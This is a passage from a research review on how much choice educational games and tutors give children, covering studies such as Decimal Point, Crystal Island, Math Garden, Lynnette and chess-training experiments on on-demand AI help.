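It is harder to explain why pupils who played less learned just as much. Perhaps they regulated their own learning well and stopped when they had learned enough. Or perhaps the game contains more practice than most pupils need, so a child who stopped halfway out of boredom would have done just as well. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) raise both possibilities in *How Does Order of Gameplay Impact Learning and Enjoyment*. An experiment could separate them by having the program decide when some pupils stop. If those pupils learned as much as the ones who chose when to stop, the choice would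 have saved time but would not be evidence of good self-regulation.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how 235 pupils from the two experiments had used their free choice. They grouped the pupils by the similarity of their routes and found four patterns:

| Route through the park | Pupils | Mini-games played | Enjoyment, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default order throughout | 89 | 24.9 | 3.7 |
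| A few games out of order, then the default | 14 | 26.9 | 3.8 |
| About the top half of the map, mostly in order | 100 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| About the left half of the map, mostly out of order | 32 | 19.6 | 3.8 |

Learning gains did not differ between the patterns. But among pupils who tended to stop early, those who wandered across the left of the map enjoyed the game more than those who kept mostly to the default order along the top (p = 0.007). Wandering may have made the game more fun, or pupils who were already having fun may have wandered more. The data can't show which, because nobody assigned the routes.

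Pupils who played all the mini-games did not enjoy the game more than those who stopped early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off or that having so many choices became tiring. In support, they note that 30% of pupils named one of their first three mini-games as their favourite. However, according to the figures as printed, about 60% named one of their last three, which does not fit well with pupils being tired by the end.

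These results make the default an important part of the design. Children could choose from 24 games, but a line drawn on the map was enough to reduce how much they used that control. Judging how much control a program gives children therefore requires looking at how they use the options as well as what the options are. The default did no measurable harm to learning here, and a child who doesn't yet know which game she needs may welcome one, though a bad suggested path would do more harm.

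The order may also have mattered little because the mini-games had so much in common. In every version, pupils had to solve each problem correctly and then explain the answer. The experiments changed only the choice between tasks, which Wood distinguished from help within a task. What pupils did inside the games may have mattered more. In their study of gender, Nguyen and colleagues pooled data from 624 players across four sets of experiments and found that boys tended to start ahead while girls tended to learn more. Girls also made fewer mistakes on the explanation questions in every data set, and in two of the four this difference statistically accounted for part of their larger gains.

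### Crystal Island: more learning and more guessing

The prediction that a fixed order would teach more came from experiments with another game, Crystal Island, developed at North Carolina State University. The player is a medical detective investigating a disease outbreak among a team of scientists on an island. Players interview patients, read about microbes, test objects in a laboratory and submit a diagnosis to the camp nurse. In *The agency effect*, Taub, Sawyer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 138 college students aged 18 to 29 to three versions of the game. Because the participants were adults, the results may not hold for ten-year-olds.

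In the free version, 68 students explored as they liked. In the restricted version, 38 students toured the buildings in a set order and could not leave one until they had spoken to everyone, read every book and article and completed the comprehension questions. After the tour, they could move between buildings freely. The remaining 32 only watched a video of an expert playing.

| Version | Test before, out of 21 | Test after | Share of possible improvement | Minutes in the game |
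|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 12.0 | 14.3 | 0.26 | 64 |
| Restricted | 12.1 | 15.3 | 0.35 | 83 |
| Video only | 12.9 | 14.1 | 0.15 | 91 |

Students in the restricted version clearly learned more than those who watched the video. Their lead over the free players is less certain (p = 0.082). It was significant with data from only 105 students but weakened in the larger sample, for which the researchers exceeded their original recruitment target only in the free version. *The Effects of Autonomy on Emotions and Learning in Game-Based Learning Environments*, based on 96 undergraduates who played the same three kinds of version, also reports the largest gains under partial restriction, even after allowing for time. Some students may have taken part in both studies, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

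The restricted version had a drawback. Once the compulsory tour was over, its players submitted diagnoses about twice as often per minute as free players (0.12 against 0.06), tested more objects and went back to the reading less. Taub and colleagues interpret this as guessing and checking, and suggest that students who never had to decide what to read got no practice in regulating their own work. That is plausible, but students who have just read everything also have less reason to read it again. Their testing phase was also shorter, so the averages imply only about three submissions each, against two for the free players. Dever, Wiedbusch and colleagues (2023) viewed restriction in the same game more favourably, reporting that it helped undergraduates to learn and to use self-regulation strategies more efficiently and accurately.

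The restriction probably helped because it made students read the articles. The test covered material in them, and free players could solve the mystery without opening them all. Time in the game did not predict learning within either interactive group, so a longer session alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. It is harder to miss the lesson in Decimal Point, because each kind of decimal problem appears in several mini-games and even a pupil who stops halfway has had a lot of practice. Taking away choice should matter more when free choice lets learners skip something they need. The restriction did not noticeably reduce interest or enjoyment, perhaps because the players didn't know that a freer version existed.

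### Two ways of giving advice

A program can also recommend an option and still let the child choose. *Assessing the Effects of Open Models of Learning and Enjoyment* (Hou, 2021) reports a Decimal Point experiment on two sources of such recommendations. An *open learner model* shows pupils the program's estimate of what they know, which most adaptive systems keep hidden. The research team also invented an *open enjoyment model*, which shows pupils how much they have liked each kind of game.

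The experiment included 159 pupils aged 10 to 12 from two public schools. The researchers randomly assigned 55 to the learning dashboard, 54 to the enjoyment dashboard and 50 to a plain list of games. Pupils with either dashboard could play any mini-game, repeat it as often as they liked and stop after 24 rounds.

The learning dashboard used Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a standard method that treats a skill as either mastered or not and estimates the probability that it is mastered. After a right answer, the program updates its estimate *P* in two steps:

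$$P' = \frac{P(1-s)}{P(1-s) + (1-P)g}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P' + (1-P')\,t$$

Here *s* is the chance that a child who has mastered the skill slips up, *g* is the chance that one who hasn't guesses correctly, and *t* is the chance that a child masters the skill during the round. After a wrong answer, the formula uses *s* in place of 1 − *s* and 1 − *g* in place of *g*. The game started with *P* at 0.4, *s* and *g* at 0.299 and *t* at 0.05. With these settings, one right answer raises the estimate from 40% to 63%, and three in a row raise it to 91%. A wrong first answer lowers it to 26%.

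The dashboard listed the five kinds of problem, with the child's weakest at the top. After three rounds, it also began recommending three mini-games, two from the weakest kind and one from the next weakest. A girl who kept misplacing numbers on the number line would see number-line games first, but could ignore them.

The enjoyment dashboard worked the same way but used a much simpler calculation. After each round, pupils rated the mini-game from one star ("not fun") to five ("crazy fun"). The program ranked the kinds of game by their average rating and recommended two games from the top kind and one from the second. Kinds that a pupil had never rated had no stars, so they started at the bottom. ZPDES, Kidlearn's algorithm, gives neglected exercises a random chance of coming up, but this ranking did not do the same for neglected games. Pupils who always followed the recommendations might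 never have discovered a game they liked better.

### Different play, similar results

| Measure | Learning dashboard | Enjoyment dashboard | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before, out of 52 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| Test straight after | 28.4 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Test a week later | 30.1 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Positive feelings about the game, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.46 |
| Rounds played | 33.2 | 26.7 | – |
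| Share of choices that repeated a game | 44% | 15% | – |
| Share of moves to a different kind of problem | 46% | 66% | – |

After allowing for the first test, the groups did not differ significantly in learning, and they did not differ in enjoyment either. But the learning dashboard led pupils to play more rounds and go back to the same games, while the enjoyment dashboard led them to try more games, switch more often between kinds of problem and stop sooner.

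The experiment can't show whether the enjoyment dashboard increased the variety of games pupils played or the learning dashboard reduced it, so it doesn't establish that advice about enjoyment encourages exploration. The plain-list group isn't a neutral baseline, because those pupils had to play each game they chose twice and couldn't return to it until they had finished all 24.

The pupils' own explanations suggest a simpler cause, that both groups were trying to complete the display they were shown. In the enjoyment group, 25 of 54 mentioned wanting to try every game, and one wanted to see everything on the map "filled in with color". In the learning group, 17 of 55 mentioned their mastery scores, and one of them was trying to fill all the skill bars. There were 24 games and a minimum of 24 rounds, so a pupil who tried each game once could colour in the whole map and leave. Like the dotted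 line, the displays may have led pupils to pursue a goal that nobody had set them.

### When everything gets five stars

The enjoyment dashboard failed to make the game more enjoyable largely because the ratings contained little information. About 60% of ratings were five stars, whether or not the game came from one of the pupil's two top-ranked kinds. If a boy gives almost everything five stars, a single four-star rating can push a kind of game down the list even though he liked it. Hou suggests that pupils may have been comparing the game with ordinary classwork, and that stopping to rate the game may have made it less fun.

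Better ratings might not solve the problem. A child's enjoyment of a game yesterday is an imperfect guide to what she will enjoy today, particularly if she liked it partly because it was new. Earlier research that Hou cites found that novelty was one of the main predictors of engagement in learning games, and a program that keeps recommending old favourites offers less of it. Pupils in the enjoyment group apparently preferred new games, and they stopped once they had tried most of them.

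We can learn little from the experiment about whether maximising enjoyment would help or harm learning, because the program recommended enjoyable games without raising enjoyment. Pupils did learn a similar amount in fewer rounds. The shorter play could be an advantage for a teacher with one hour of class time, though a commercial designer might count it as a failure of engagement.

### Did following the advice help?

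Among pupils with the learning dashboard, those who followed its advice more often finished with a higher score on their weakest skill and did better on both later tests. Hou counted a choice as following the advice if the game was one of the two kinds the pupil was weakest at, whether or not the program had recommended that particular game. Always following the advice, compared with never following it, was associated with about 8.7 more points out of 52 on the first later test. Actual differences between pupils were much smaller, and a typical difference of one standard deviation in how often they followed the advice corresponded to about 1.7 points.

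Pupils who followed the advice more often tended to do better, but this doesn't establish that the advice improved their performance, as the paper describes it. The researchers randomly assigned the dashboards, but each pupil decided how often to follow the advice. If two girls get the same score on the first test but one is more patient with things she finds difficult, her patience may lead her both to choose the number line again and to learn more, with or without a dashboard. The analysis allowed for the first test score but not for patience, motivation or skill at self-regulation. Pupils who followed the advice also raised their weakest skill, but a more patient pupil would probably do that too.

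The randomised comparison does allow a conclusion about cause, and it found no benefit to test scores from the learning dashboard. Perhaps the advice is good but pupils didn't take enough of it. They chose one of the two weakest kinds 47% of the time, compared with the 40% expected if they had picked among the five kinds at random. The enjoyment group's figure was almost the same, at 46%. On average, pupils did not follow either dashboard very closely.

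Hou proposes a direct test, modelled on an experiment with Lynnette, an algebra tutor in which pupils and program share the choice of problems. One group would see the learning dashboard and choose games freely, as before. The other would see the same dashboard but could choose only from games for their two weakest skills. The program would therefore determine which skills children practised, while leaving them a choice of games.

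## Sharing the choice of task and difficulty between child and system

Hou's proposed experiment would leave the final choice of game to the pupil. In Math Garden, a Dutch website where primary-school children practise arithmetic, the child instead chooses how hard the work should be, and the program finds problems that are that hard for her.

Math Garden opened in 2008, originally to collect data for research on how children learn mathematics. It and two sister sites for language practice now have a combined total of about 40,000 players a week, according to *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025). Each game appears as a plant. A child picks a plant, chooses easy, medium or difficult, and gets ten problems. She can press a question mark to see the answer and skip the problem, or leave the game between problems.

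The program decides which games are open to the child and which to recommend, but she is free to choose among the open ones. It avoids sending her back to her weakest topics every day because that might put her off practising. Decimal Point's learning dashboard, by contrast, always listed the weakest skill first. The program also gives her virtual coins for right answers, with more for difficult problems and recommended games.

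### How the program finds a matching problem

Math Garden adapts the Elo system, which chess players use to rank themselves. A chess player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (2011) applied this to arithmetic by treating each problem as the child's opponent. In the simplest version, the chance *E* that a child with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ is

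$$E = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

and after each answer the program updates both ratings:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + K(S-E), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta - K(S-E)$$

Here *S* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *K* controls how much each answer changes the rating. Suppose a girl has a rating of 1.0 and gets a problem rated −0.1. Her chance of solving it is 75%. If *K* is 0.2, a right answer raises her rating by 0.05 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.15. As long as she gets three out of four right, the gains and losses cancel. If she does better, her rating climbs and the problems get harder.

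Vermeiren and colleagues found a flaw in the simple version when they looked at their own data. As children improve, they gain points and the problems lose them, so in one game the average problem rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years, although the problems had not changed. The program now adjusts problem ratings in pairs, raising one and lowering the other, to keep the average fixed.

To choose a problem, the program runs the first formula backwards. For a target success rate *P*, it needs a difficulty of

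$$\delta = \theta + \ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

The system varies the target difficulty slightly at random, finds the ten problems closest to the result, and gives the child the one that players have seen least.

| Level | Intended success rate | Gap between ability and difficulty, simple version | Gap under the current scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 60% | 0.41 | about 0.6 |
| Medium | 75% | 1.10 | about 1.6 |
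| Easy | 90% | 2.20 | about 3.1 |

The last column differs because the real score also depends on speed. A child with 20 seconds to answer sees 20 coins, which disappear at one per second. If she answers correctly after 8 seconds, she keeps 12 coins and *S* is 0.6, the share of time left. If she answers incorrectly, she loses 2 coins and *S* is −0.1, however fast she was. Before 2019 she would have lost 12 coins for a wrong answer after 8 seconds, but schools reported that pupils hated losing so many. Vermeiren and colleagues give the correction for the medium level, and the other two figures follow from their formula.

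The designers take speed into account partly because they want children to succeed often. In the simple version, the information in one answer is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the child's chance of answering correctly, so it is greatest when that chance is 50%. When the chance is 90%, an answer gives only 36% as much information, because the child was very likely to get it right anyway. Response times make up some of this loss, so the program needs them more when the problems are easier.

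### Success rates, practice and anxiety

Jansen and colleagues tested the three success rates in *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (2013). They divided 207 children in grades 3 to 6, aged roughly 8 to 12, among a control group and three groups that used the program for six weeks. These three groups differed only in the success rate the researchers set, so the children had no say in the difficulty.

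Mathematics performance improved only in the groups that practised. The higher the success rate, the more problems the children attempted and the more they improved. Anxiety about maths fell by the same amount in every group, including the control group, so frequent success doesn't seem to have caused the drop. The children's belief in their own competence improved modestly.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that success leads to more practice and practice to better performance. That fits the results, but children also get through easy problems faster, so a higher count may reflect less time per problem as well as greater willingness to practise. The experiment doesn't show that an easy problem teaches more than a hard one. If every child had done the same number of problems, the group given difficult problems might have learned more.

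Results from other settings are less favourable to easy problems. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a geography program for secondary pupils in which choosing easier questions raised motivation but slowed learning. Harder questions went with faster learning and no loss of motivation.

Designers often justify a success rate of about 75% as the optimal challenge, between boredom and frustration. But it's hard to tell from an average how often errors come in a row. If errors were independent, a child with a 60% success rate would get three wrong in a row in almost a third of ten-problem games. This would happen in about one game in ten at 75%, and in fewer than one in a hundred at 90%. Real errors probably cluster more than this, since a child who doesn't know how to carry will fail every problem that needs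 it.

Johansson, Savi and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Strikes and Who is Out* that such runs of errors strongly increased the chance that a child would quit a game before its end. They used data from more than 200,000 pupils on the same Dutch platform. Some children hardly reacted while others were very likely to quit, and these differences were stable across addition and subtraction. So 75% may be a comfortable challenge for one nine-year-old and too much for a classmate with the same rating.

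The rating can also be wrong, especially for a newcomer. In the simple version, if the rating is one point too high, a child on the medium level will succeed only 52% of the time. The program adjusts ratings in larger steps during a child's first 20 answers to correct such errors quickly.

Susanne de Mooij, a researcher who studies adaptive programs, told Kathryn Bates in an interview that pupils have 8 to 20 seconds per problem and that this time pressure is too much for some of them. Teachers have asked for a way to switch the limit off, but the algorithm depends on it. Children can hide the disappearing coins, but neither they nor their teachers can remove the time limit. For a slow, careful child, control over the time limit may matter more than being able to choose "easy".

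### When the child sets the level

Jansen and colleagues later studied the choice of level in *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (2016). In records from 40,329 children in grades 1 to 6, the preferred success rate varied between children and was related to gender, age and ability. An experiment with 192 children in grades 3 to 6 then compared those who could choose their success rate with those who couldn't. The children seemed to appreciate the choice, but it did not increase their practice, skill or belief in their own ability.

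As in the first Decimal Point experiment, choice brought neither clear benefit nor clear harm. The lack of harm may be partly because a bad choice of level in Math Garden has limited consequences. "Easy" is relative to the child's current rating, so a boy who always chooses it still gets harder problems as his rating rises. He can't spend the year on sums he mastered in September, as he could if he picked his own exercises.

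Kooi and colleagues studied how children choose difficulty by following 98 Dutch fifth graders, with a mean age of just over 11, through four lessons on volume with Gynzy, a practice program common in Dutch schools. On a second tablet, the pupils set goals, saw their progress and could switch between three levels of difficulty, with success rates of about 85%, 75% and 65%. One group never changed the level. Two groups changed it a few times, one mostly towards hard and the other mostly towards easy. A fourth group switched often among all three levels.

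The pupils improved, and Kooi and colleagues think they chose levels in line with their needs. But no group worked with levels chosen entirely by the program, so the improvement may have come from the lessons and the practice. The researchers also had to drop one of three topics because its problems varied too little in difficulty. Pupils who asked for easier problems on that topic could not get them, so the control over difficulty they had on the screen changed almost nothing.

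Sometimes children work harder when they have slightly less control. Some Math Garden players pressed the question mark button to skip problems without trying them, perhaps to get to the next coins sooner. Savi, Ruijs and colleagues compared versions in which the button was available at once or after three, six or nine seconds. The delay gave children time to think but still let them skip. It reduced skipping, and the researchers concluded that the children were probably making more effort.

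### Lynnette: choosing with feedback

Lynnette, the algebra tutor that inspired Hou's proposal, offers a choice of content as well as difficulty. It teaches pupils to solve linear equations step by step. In 2016 Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven tested it with 200 American pupils in grades 6 to 8, aged about 11 to 14. One group chose which type of equation to practise, and the program picked the problem. These pupils could see how far they had mastered each type, and feedback on their choices encouraged them to tackle types they had not yet mastered. The program made all the choices for the other group.

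Pupils who shared the choice of problems with the tutor learned more about solving equations than those who did not. They also knew more about how to select problems well. But they did not make better selections in later work, and they did not enjoy the tutor more. A pupil may know that she should practise what she finds hard and still pick a familiar equation when nobody comments on her choice.

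The experiment is good evidence for the whole package, but it can't isolate the effect of choice, because only the pupils who chose got feedback on choosing. The feedback may have been the important part. Decimal Point's learning dashboard also showed pupils their weakest skills, but they could ignore it, and it did not improve their test scores. The two programs differ in subject and pupils' ages, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing whether the feedback was responsible would require a third group with Lynnette's mastery display and free choice but no feedback.

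### A loop that widens the choice

Math Garden gives a choice of level to a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old alike, and to a child who always chooses badly. Brod, Kucirkova and colleagues (2023), in *Agency in Educational Technology*, propose that programs should adapt the amount of choice as well as the exercises. They begin with four questions for designers:

- **What** can the child choose? It might be the content, the order of activities, the look of the screen or a character to represent her.
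- **When** can she choose? It might be only at the start and end of an activity, at certain milestones, or throughout.
- **Where** does the choice appear? It might be on the main menu or inside the exercise.
- **Who** decides? The child or the program may have full control, or the program may share it with the child, a teacher or a parent.

The answers describe learner control more precisely than a scale from low to high. For instance, Kidlearn let children choose pictures before every exercise, which gave them control only over its appearance.

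Brod and colleagues then describe a three-step loop. The program estimates what the child knows and how well she can manage her own learning. It uses these estimates to decide how much choice to give her, then updates them from her progress and adjusts how much choice she has. They reason that beginners often choose badly because they know too little to judge a task, while close guidance can get in the way of learners who already know the subject. In an article for BOLD, a website about children's learning, they suggest that an app might let a young beginner choose only how the app looks, and let a child who progresses quickly pick her next activity.

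Suppose a nine-year-old, Mila, is starting fractions. In the first week, she chooses a background for the main menu and the program makes all the other choices. By the second week, she can tell which of two simple fractions is larger. After each set of ten problems, the program now offers her a choice of two equally suitable sets, one on number lines and one on sharing pizzas.

In the third week, she can also choose easy, medium or difficult, and the program asks how many of the next ten she expects to get right. She chooses difficult, predicts nine and gets four. The program still lets her choose the difficulty but shows her the two numbers side by side. A week later she predicts six and gets six, so the program opens the full menu of fraction topics and lets her decide when to move on. When the class starts decimals, the program narrows her choices again because she knows little about the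 topic. Her choices should widen faster this time if she has kept some of her skill at judging her own work.

### Who decides that a child is ready?

With this loop, the program that chooses Mila's exercises would also decide how much choice she gets. But Mila never made that decision herself, and somebody always has to. The designers of Decimal Point set the limit for every child in advance, without knowing any of them, whereas an adaptive limit can at least be loosened later.

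That answer works well for learner control, but it may not support perceived autonomy. Children may take for granted a menu that everyone has, but see one that opens after good results as a reward and feel punished when it closes. Explaining the rule to the child and letting her or her teacher overrule it would help. Brod and colleagues include teachers among those who can share control, and note that a teacher knows the child well.

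The loop could also hold back children who learn slowly. A boy who struggles with fractions would get fewer choices, and so less practice in choosing, which might make him seem unready for longer than necessary. Using quick progress as the sign of readiness, as in the BOLD example, would make this worse. Brod and colleagues also cite research showing that children need some choice in order to develop metacognitive skills. A designer could therefore guarantee every child some choice, such as between two equally useful exercises. The program could also consider how well a child judges his own work, and not only how fast he learns, because a slow learner who knows he is stuck may choose better than a fast learner who never checks his work.

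That judgement is hard to measure. Right answers show whether Mila can compare fractions, but they don't directly show her metacognition. Her predictions are one possible measure, but she could predict accurately every time by choosing problems she is sure to get right. Brod and colleagues also want the program to take into account her executive functions, the mental abilities that let her hold information in mind, resist distraction and switch between tasks. Right answers don't directly show those either.

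A rough measure of readiness may be good enough if mistakes are easy to correct, for example if the program adds one option at a time and can remove it a week later. The measure would still have to work better than a simpler rule, such as giving all nine-year-olds the same choices. An experiment could compare the two approaches and include a third group, in which each child's choices widen on a schedule copied from another child. If the third group did as well as the group whose readiness was measured, the benefit would come from widening the choices gradually and not from measuring readiness. In 2023 Brod and colleagues knew of no program that adapted control in this way, apart from experiments on the selection of tasks.

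### Which decisions do pupils want?

In a 2026 design study, *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima asked 16 German pupils aged 12 to 18 how much control they would want in a classroom with AI. The pupils looked at storyboards in which either a pupil or an AI system made a decision, each with a good and a bad ending. In one, a pupil chose easy homework and then faced a test on something else.

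Their wishes varied with the decision being made. They cared most about who could see their learning data. One said the data "is what I am", and another described a constant pressure not to make a mistake. They were much more willing to let a teacher or an AI choose their exercises, because they expected many pupils to take the easy option. Some liked the idea of a tutor for every pupil, while others thought only a person could see whether they had understood. They would let an AI organise group work but doubted it could understand who gets on with whom. Many wanted the teacher to have the last word.

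The study had only sixteen volunteers, who were older than the children in Math Garden and were reacting to imagined classrooms, so it can't show what most pupils want. Nor does a pupil's willingness to hand over a decision show that doing so is good for her. But the study does suggest a gap in the loop. Brod and colleagues list content, order, appearance and characters as things a child might choose, but not who sees her mistakes. An app could give Mila more and more choice over her fractions work but still send every wrong answer to her teacher, leaving her no say in the decision she cares about most.

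### Cautious choosers in a simulation

Researchers can also simulate limits on choice before trying them with children. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, simulated groups of 1,000 learners working with a maths tutor until they had mastered every skill. The simulation's settings came from the records of 261 American middle and high school pupils, with one set of records covering equations and the other graphs.

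Each simulated learner picked a skill by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the weakest skill or alternating between skills. The tutor then picked a problem that used that skill. Noh and colleagues counted overpractice, meaning practice of a skill after the tutor's estimate of mastery reached 95%. Some overpractice is unavoidable, because one problem often involves several skills and the learner may have already mastered most of them.

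Seven of the eight rules they highlight led to little overpractice. The exception was the rule of a cautious learner, who always chose the skill whose mastery score would fall least after a mistake. With the default settings for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the method behind Decimal Point's dashboard, a mistake lowers a score of 99% to about 94% but a score of 60% to about 34%. A learner who wants to protect her scores will therefore keep practicing skills she already knows.

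| Simulated learners | Average overpractice, equations | Average overpractice, graphs |
|---|---|---|
| The seven other rules | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Cautious, free choice | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Cautious, choice limited to unmastered skills closest to mastery | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious, choice limited to weaker skills | 12.9 | 14.5 |

A limited menu solved most of the problem for cautious learners and made little difference to most of the others. Giving cautious learners harder problems within the skill they had chosen worked almost as well for equations, reducing overpractice to 2.0. Noh and colleagues conclude that tutors should limit choice only for pupils whose way of choosing causes problems. This would also partly address the worry about slow learners, because a pupil who was far behind in algebra could keep a full menu as long as she chose sensibly.

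The simulation counts all overpractice as waste, though, and its learners never get bored, change their approach or give up. Jansen's pupils did more problems and learned more when they succeeded more often, and Johansson's data suggest that some children leave after a few errors in a row. A real pupil who keeps choosing skills she already knows may be wasting time, or she may need that practice to keep going. Removing those skills from the menu saves about 30 rounds of practice in the simulation, but in a classroom it might also make her stop earlier. Noh and colleagues present the simulation as a way to decide which limits are worth testing with real pupils.

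## Help on request compared with help timed by the system

A child can get stuck even on a suitable problem that she chose herself. If she decides when to get help, she can go wrong in two ways. *Help abuse* means using help to get past a problem without thinking about it, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appears. *Help avoidance* means guessing, struggling on or giving up instead of asking for help that would be useful.

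Researchers also classify requests by their purpose. A child makes an *instrumental* request to learn how to do the work, and an *executive* request to have it done for them. In the shop game, Lee would make an instrumental request by asking what the silver coin was worth, and an executive one by asking whether he could afford the eraser.

In principle, a program that times its own help avoids both problems. Some striking recent evidence for this approach comes from chess clubs.

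### Twelve weeks of chess training

In 2025 Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported an experiment with 216 chess-club members who trained at home on an app for 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that about half the members were 18 or younger and all had trained for at least a year. Their coaches invited them and reminded them to practise, and the researchers paid them $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

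The students played against a chess program set to their own level. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, when a position offered an important opportunity, the app alerted students that there was an optimal move but didn't reveal it. After they moved, the app either confirmed their choice or showed the missed move and explained why it mattered. All students got this help, and one randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

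In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that over the 12 weeks, students without the button improved by 64% at playing without AI help, and students with it by 30%. The app included test games and quizzes as well as training games, but neither the article nor the project's page gives the scale behind the percentages, so they can't be converted into chess ratings or compared with effect sizes from other experiments. It is safer to say that students with the button gained less than half as much as those without it.

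The gap remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Glessmer notes that both groups gained more than club members who had not taken part. Those members may simply have been less keen, however.

### Asking more and enjoying it less

Students with the button used it about five times a game in the first week. By the twelfth week, they used it 11 times a game, or once every three or four moves. At first they did better in training games than the students without it, but the others eventually caught up. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games.

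Playing fewer games can explain only part of their smaller gain. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, but their gain was 30%. They presumably also learned less from each game.

Many of them knew what was happening. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one told the interviewers. In the survey, many reported that clicking the button reduced their sense of accomplishment. When the researchers asked which training they would want in future, 40% of the group chose "no tips", more than chose any other option. Another student said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." The published accounts include no direct measure of perceived autonomy, but these comments suggest that students can have more control over help yet feel less in charge of their own thinking.

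Skill did not protect students, since strong players over-used the button as weak ones did. More motivated students lost less, but they still did worse than similar students without the button. Poulidis measured motivation by the hours a week students had spent on chess before the experiment, which may reflect habit or an ambitious parent as much as interest in chess.

INSEAD Knowledge and Knowledge at Wharton break the results down by skill and motivation but not by age, so we don't know whether a 13-year-old lost more from having the button than an adult did. The result may not hold for an eight-year-old learning fractions.

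Poulidis also reports that the damage came from requests on positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests on very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that students learn most from problems they can just about solve. But although the researchers assigned the button at random, students chose when to click it. A student who asks for help with a manageable position may be tired or bored, and that could reduce learning too.

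### Who timed the help, or what the help was?

The button let students choose when to get help, but it also gave them a different kind of help. It told them what to play, while the automatic alert told them to look harder. The experiment therefore can't show that help on request is worse than the same help timed by a program.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a shorter experiment in which the program decided when to help and only the type of help varied. The roughly 300 players came from 55 countries and ranged from amateurs to professionals, but the article doesn't give their ages. In some games the program revealed the best move at critical moments. In others it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help. Players who saw the best move chose better on that turn, but then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Flags improved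 the immediate choice by less but led to stronger play afterwards. So an unrequested solution can do some harm too, though the experiment measured play within a game, not learning over weeks.

Less experienced players benefited less from the flags and often needed more explicit help. Most children are beginners at what they are studying, so being told only to "look carefully here" may not be enough for them.

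The more successful group in the 12-week experiment also saw many solutions, so seeing solutions can't be the whole problem. Those students saw the best move after making their own, whereas the button let students see it before they moved.

Learners who can ask for feedback after an attempt may not ask when it would help them most. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed the records of 52,000 chess players on lichess.org, a free site where players can replay a game and get a chess program's feedback on every move (*Who Benefits from AI?*, 2024). The players were far more likely to ask for feedback after doing well than after doing badly, yet their play improved after feedback on failures and got worse after feedback on successes. Because the players chose when to get feedback, other differences between the players or games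 may explain some of this pattern.

| Type of help | The program chose when | The player chose when |
|---|---|---|
| A nudge to look carefully | Both groups in the 12-week experiment; some games in the shorter one | Not tested |
| The best move, before the player moves | Some games in the shorter experiment | The button group in the 12-week experiment |
| The best move, after the player moves | Both groups in the 12-week experiment | Online players' records |

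For designers, the most important missing group is students with a button that gave only nudges. If they learned as much as students with automatic alerts, the 12-week result would be due to easy access to solutions, not to who timed the help. Another useful group would get revealed moves as often as the button group had asked for them, but at moments the program chose. For now, the results support withholding solutions until the student has tried, but they don't settle whether students should be allowed to ask for help.

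### Physics hints, sent or requested

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, tested both arrangements with Grade 10 pupils, about 15 or 16 years old, at a high school in southwest China. Each of the two experiments lasted five weeks and was done on paper because the school did not allow smart devices in classrooms.

In the first, pupils reported the homework problems they had got wrong, and the system sent the same problems back to two groups two days and seven days later. One group also got AI-written hints, which explained the relevant ideas and suggested a way to start but gave no formulas or answers. This group had a separate booklet of workbook answers in case the hints weren't enough. The other group got only the problems and the workbook answers, and a control group got nothing back. The researchers call this compulsory use because teachers required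 pupils to report their mistakes and use the feedback, though a pupil could still leave a hint unread.

The second experiment ran the following semester in the same year group. One group could ask for a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems, and received it the next day. Pupils in a shared-control group could only report a problem, and the system chose the type of help. A control group again received no help.

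The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with the control group. Dai and colleagues divided the pupils into thirds by their earlier exam scores. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI hints sent by the system** | | | |
| Pupils with help / control | 15 / 14 | 14 / 17 | 13 / 10 |
| Exam score | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.67* |
| Self-regulation | −0.48* | −0.17 | −0.31 |
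| **Workbook answers sent by the system** | | | |
| Pupils with help / control | 12 / 14 | 10 / 17 | 16 / 10 |
| Exam score | −0.04 | −0.54* | 0.74 |
| Self-regulation | −0.97* | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| **Help on request** | | | |
| Pupils with help / control | 26 / 32 | 34 / 23 | 27 / 36 |
| Exam score | 0.38* | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Learner autonomy questionnaire | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.38* |

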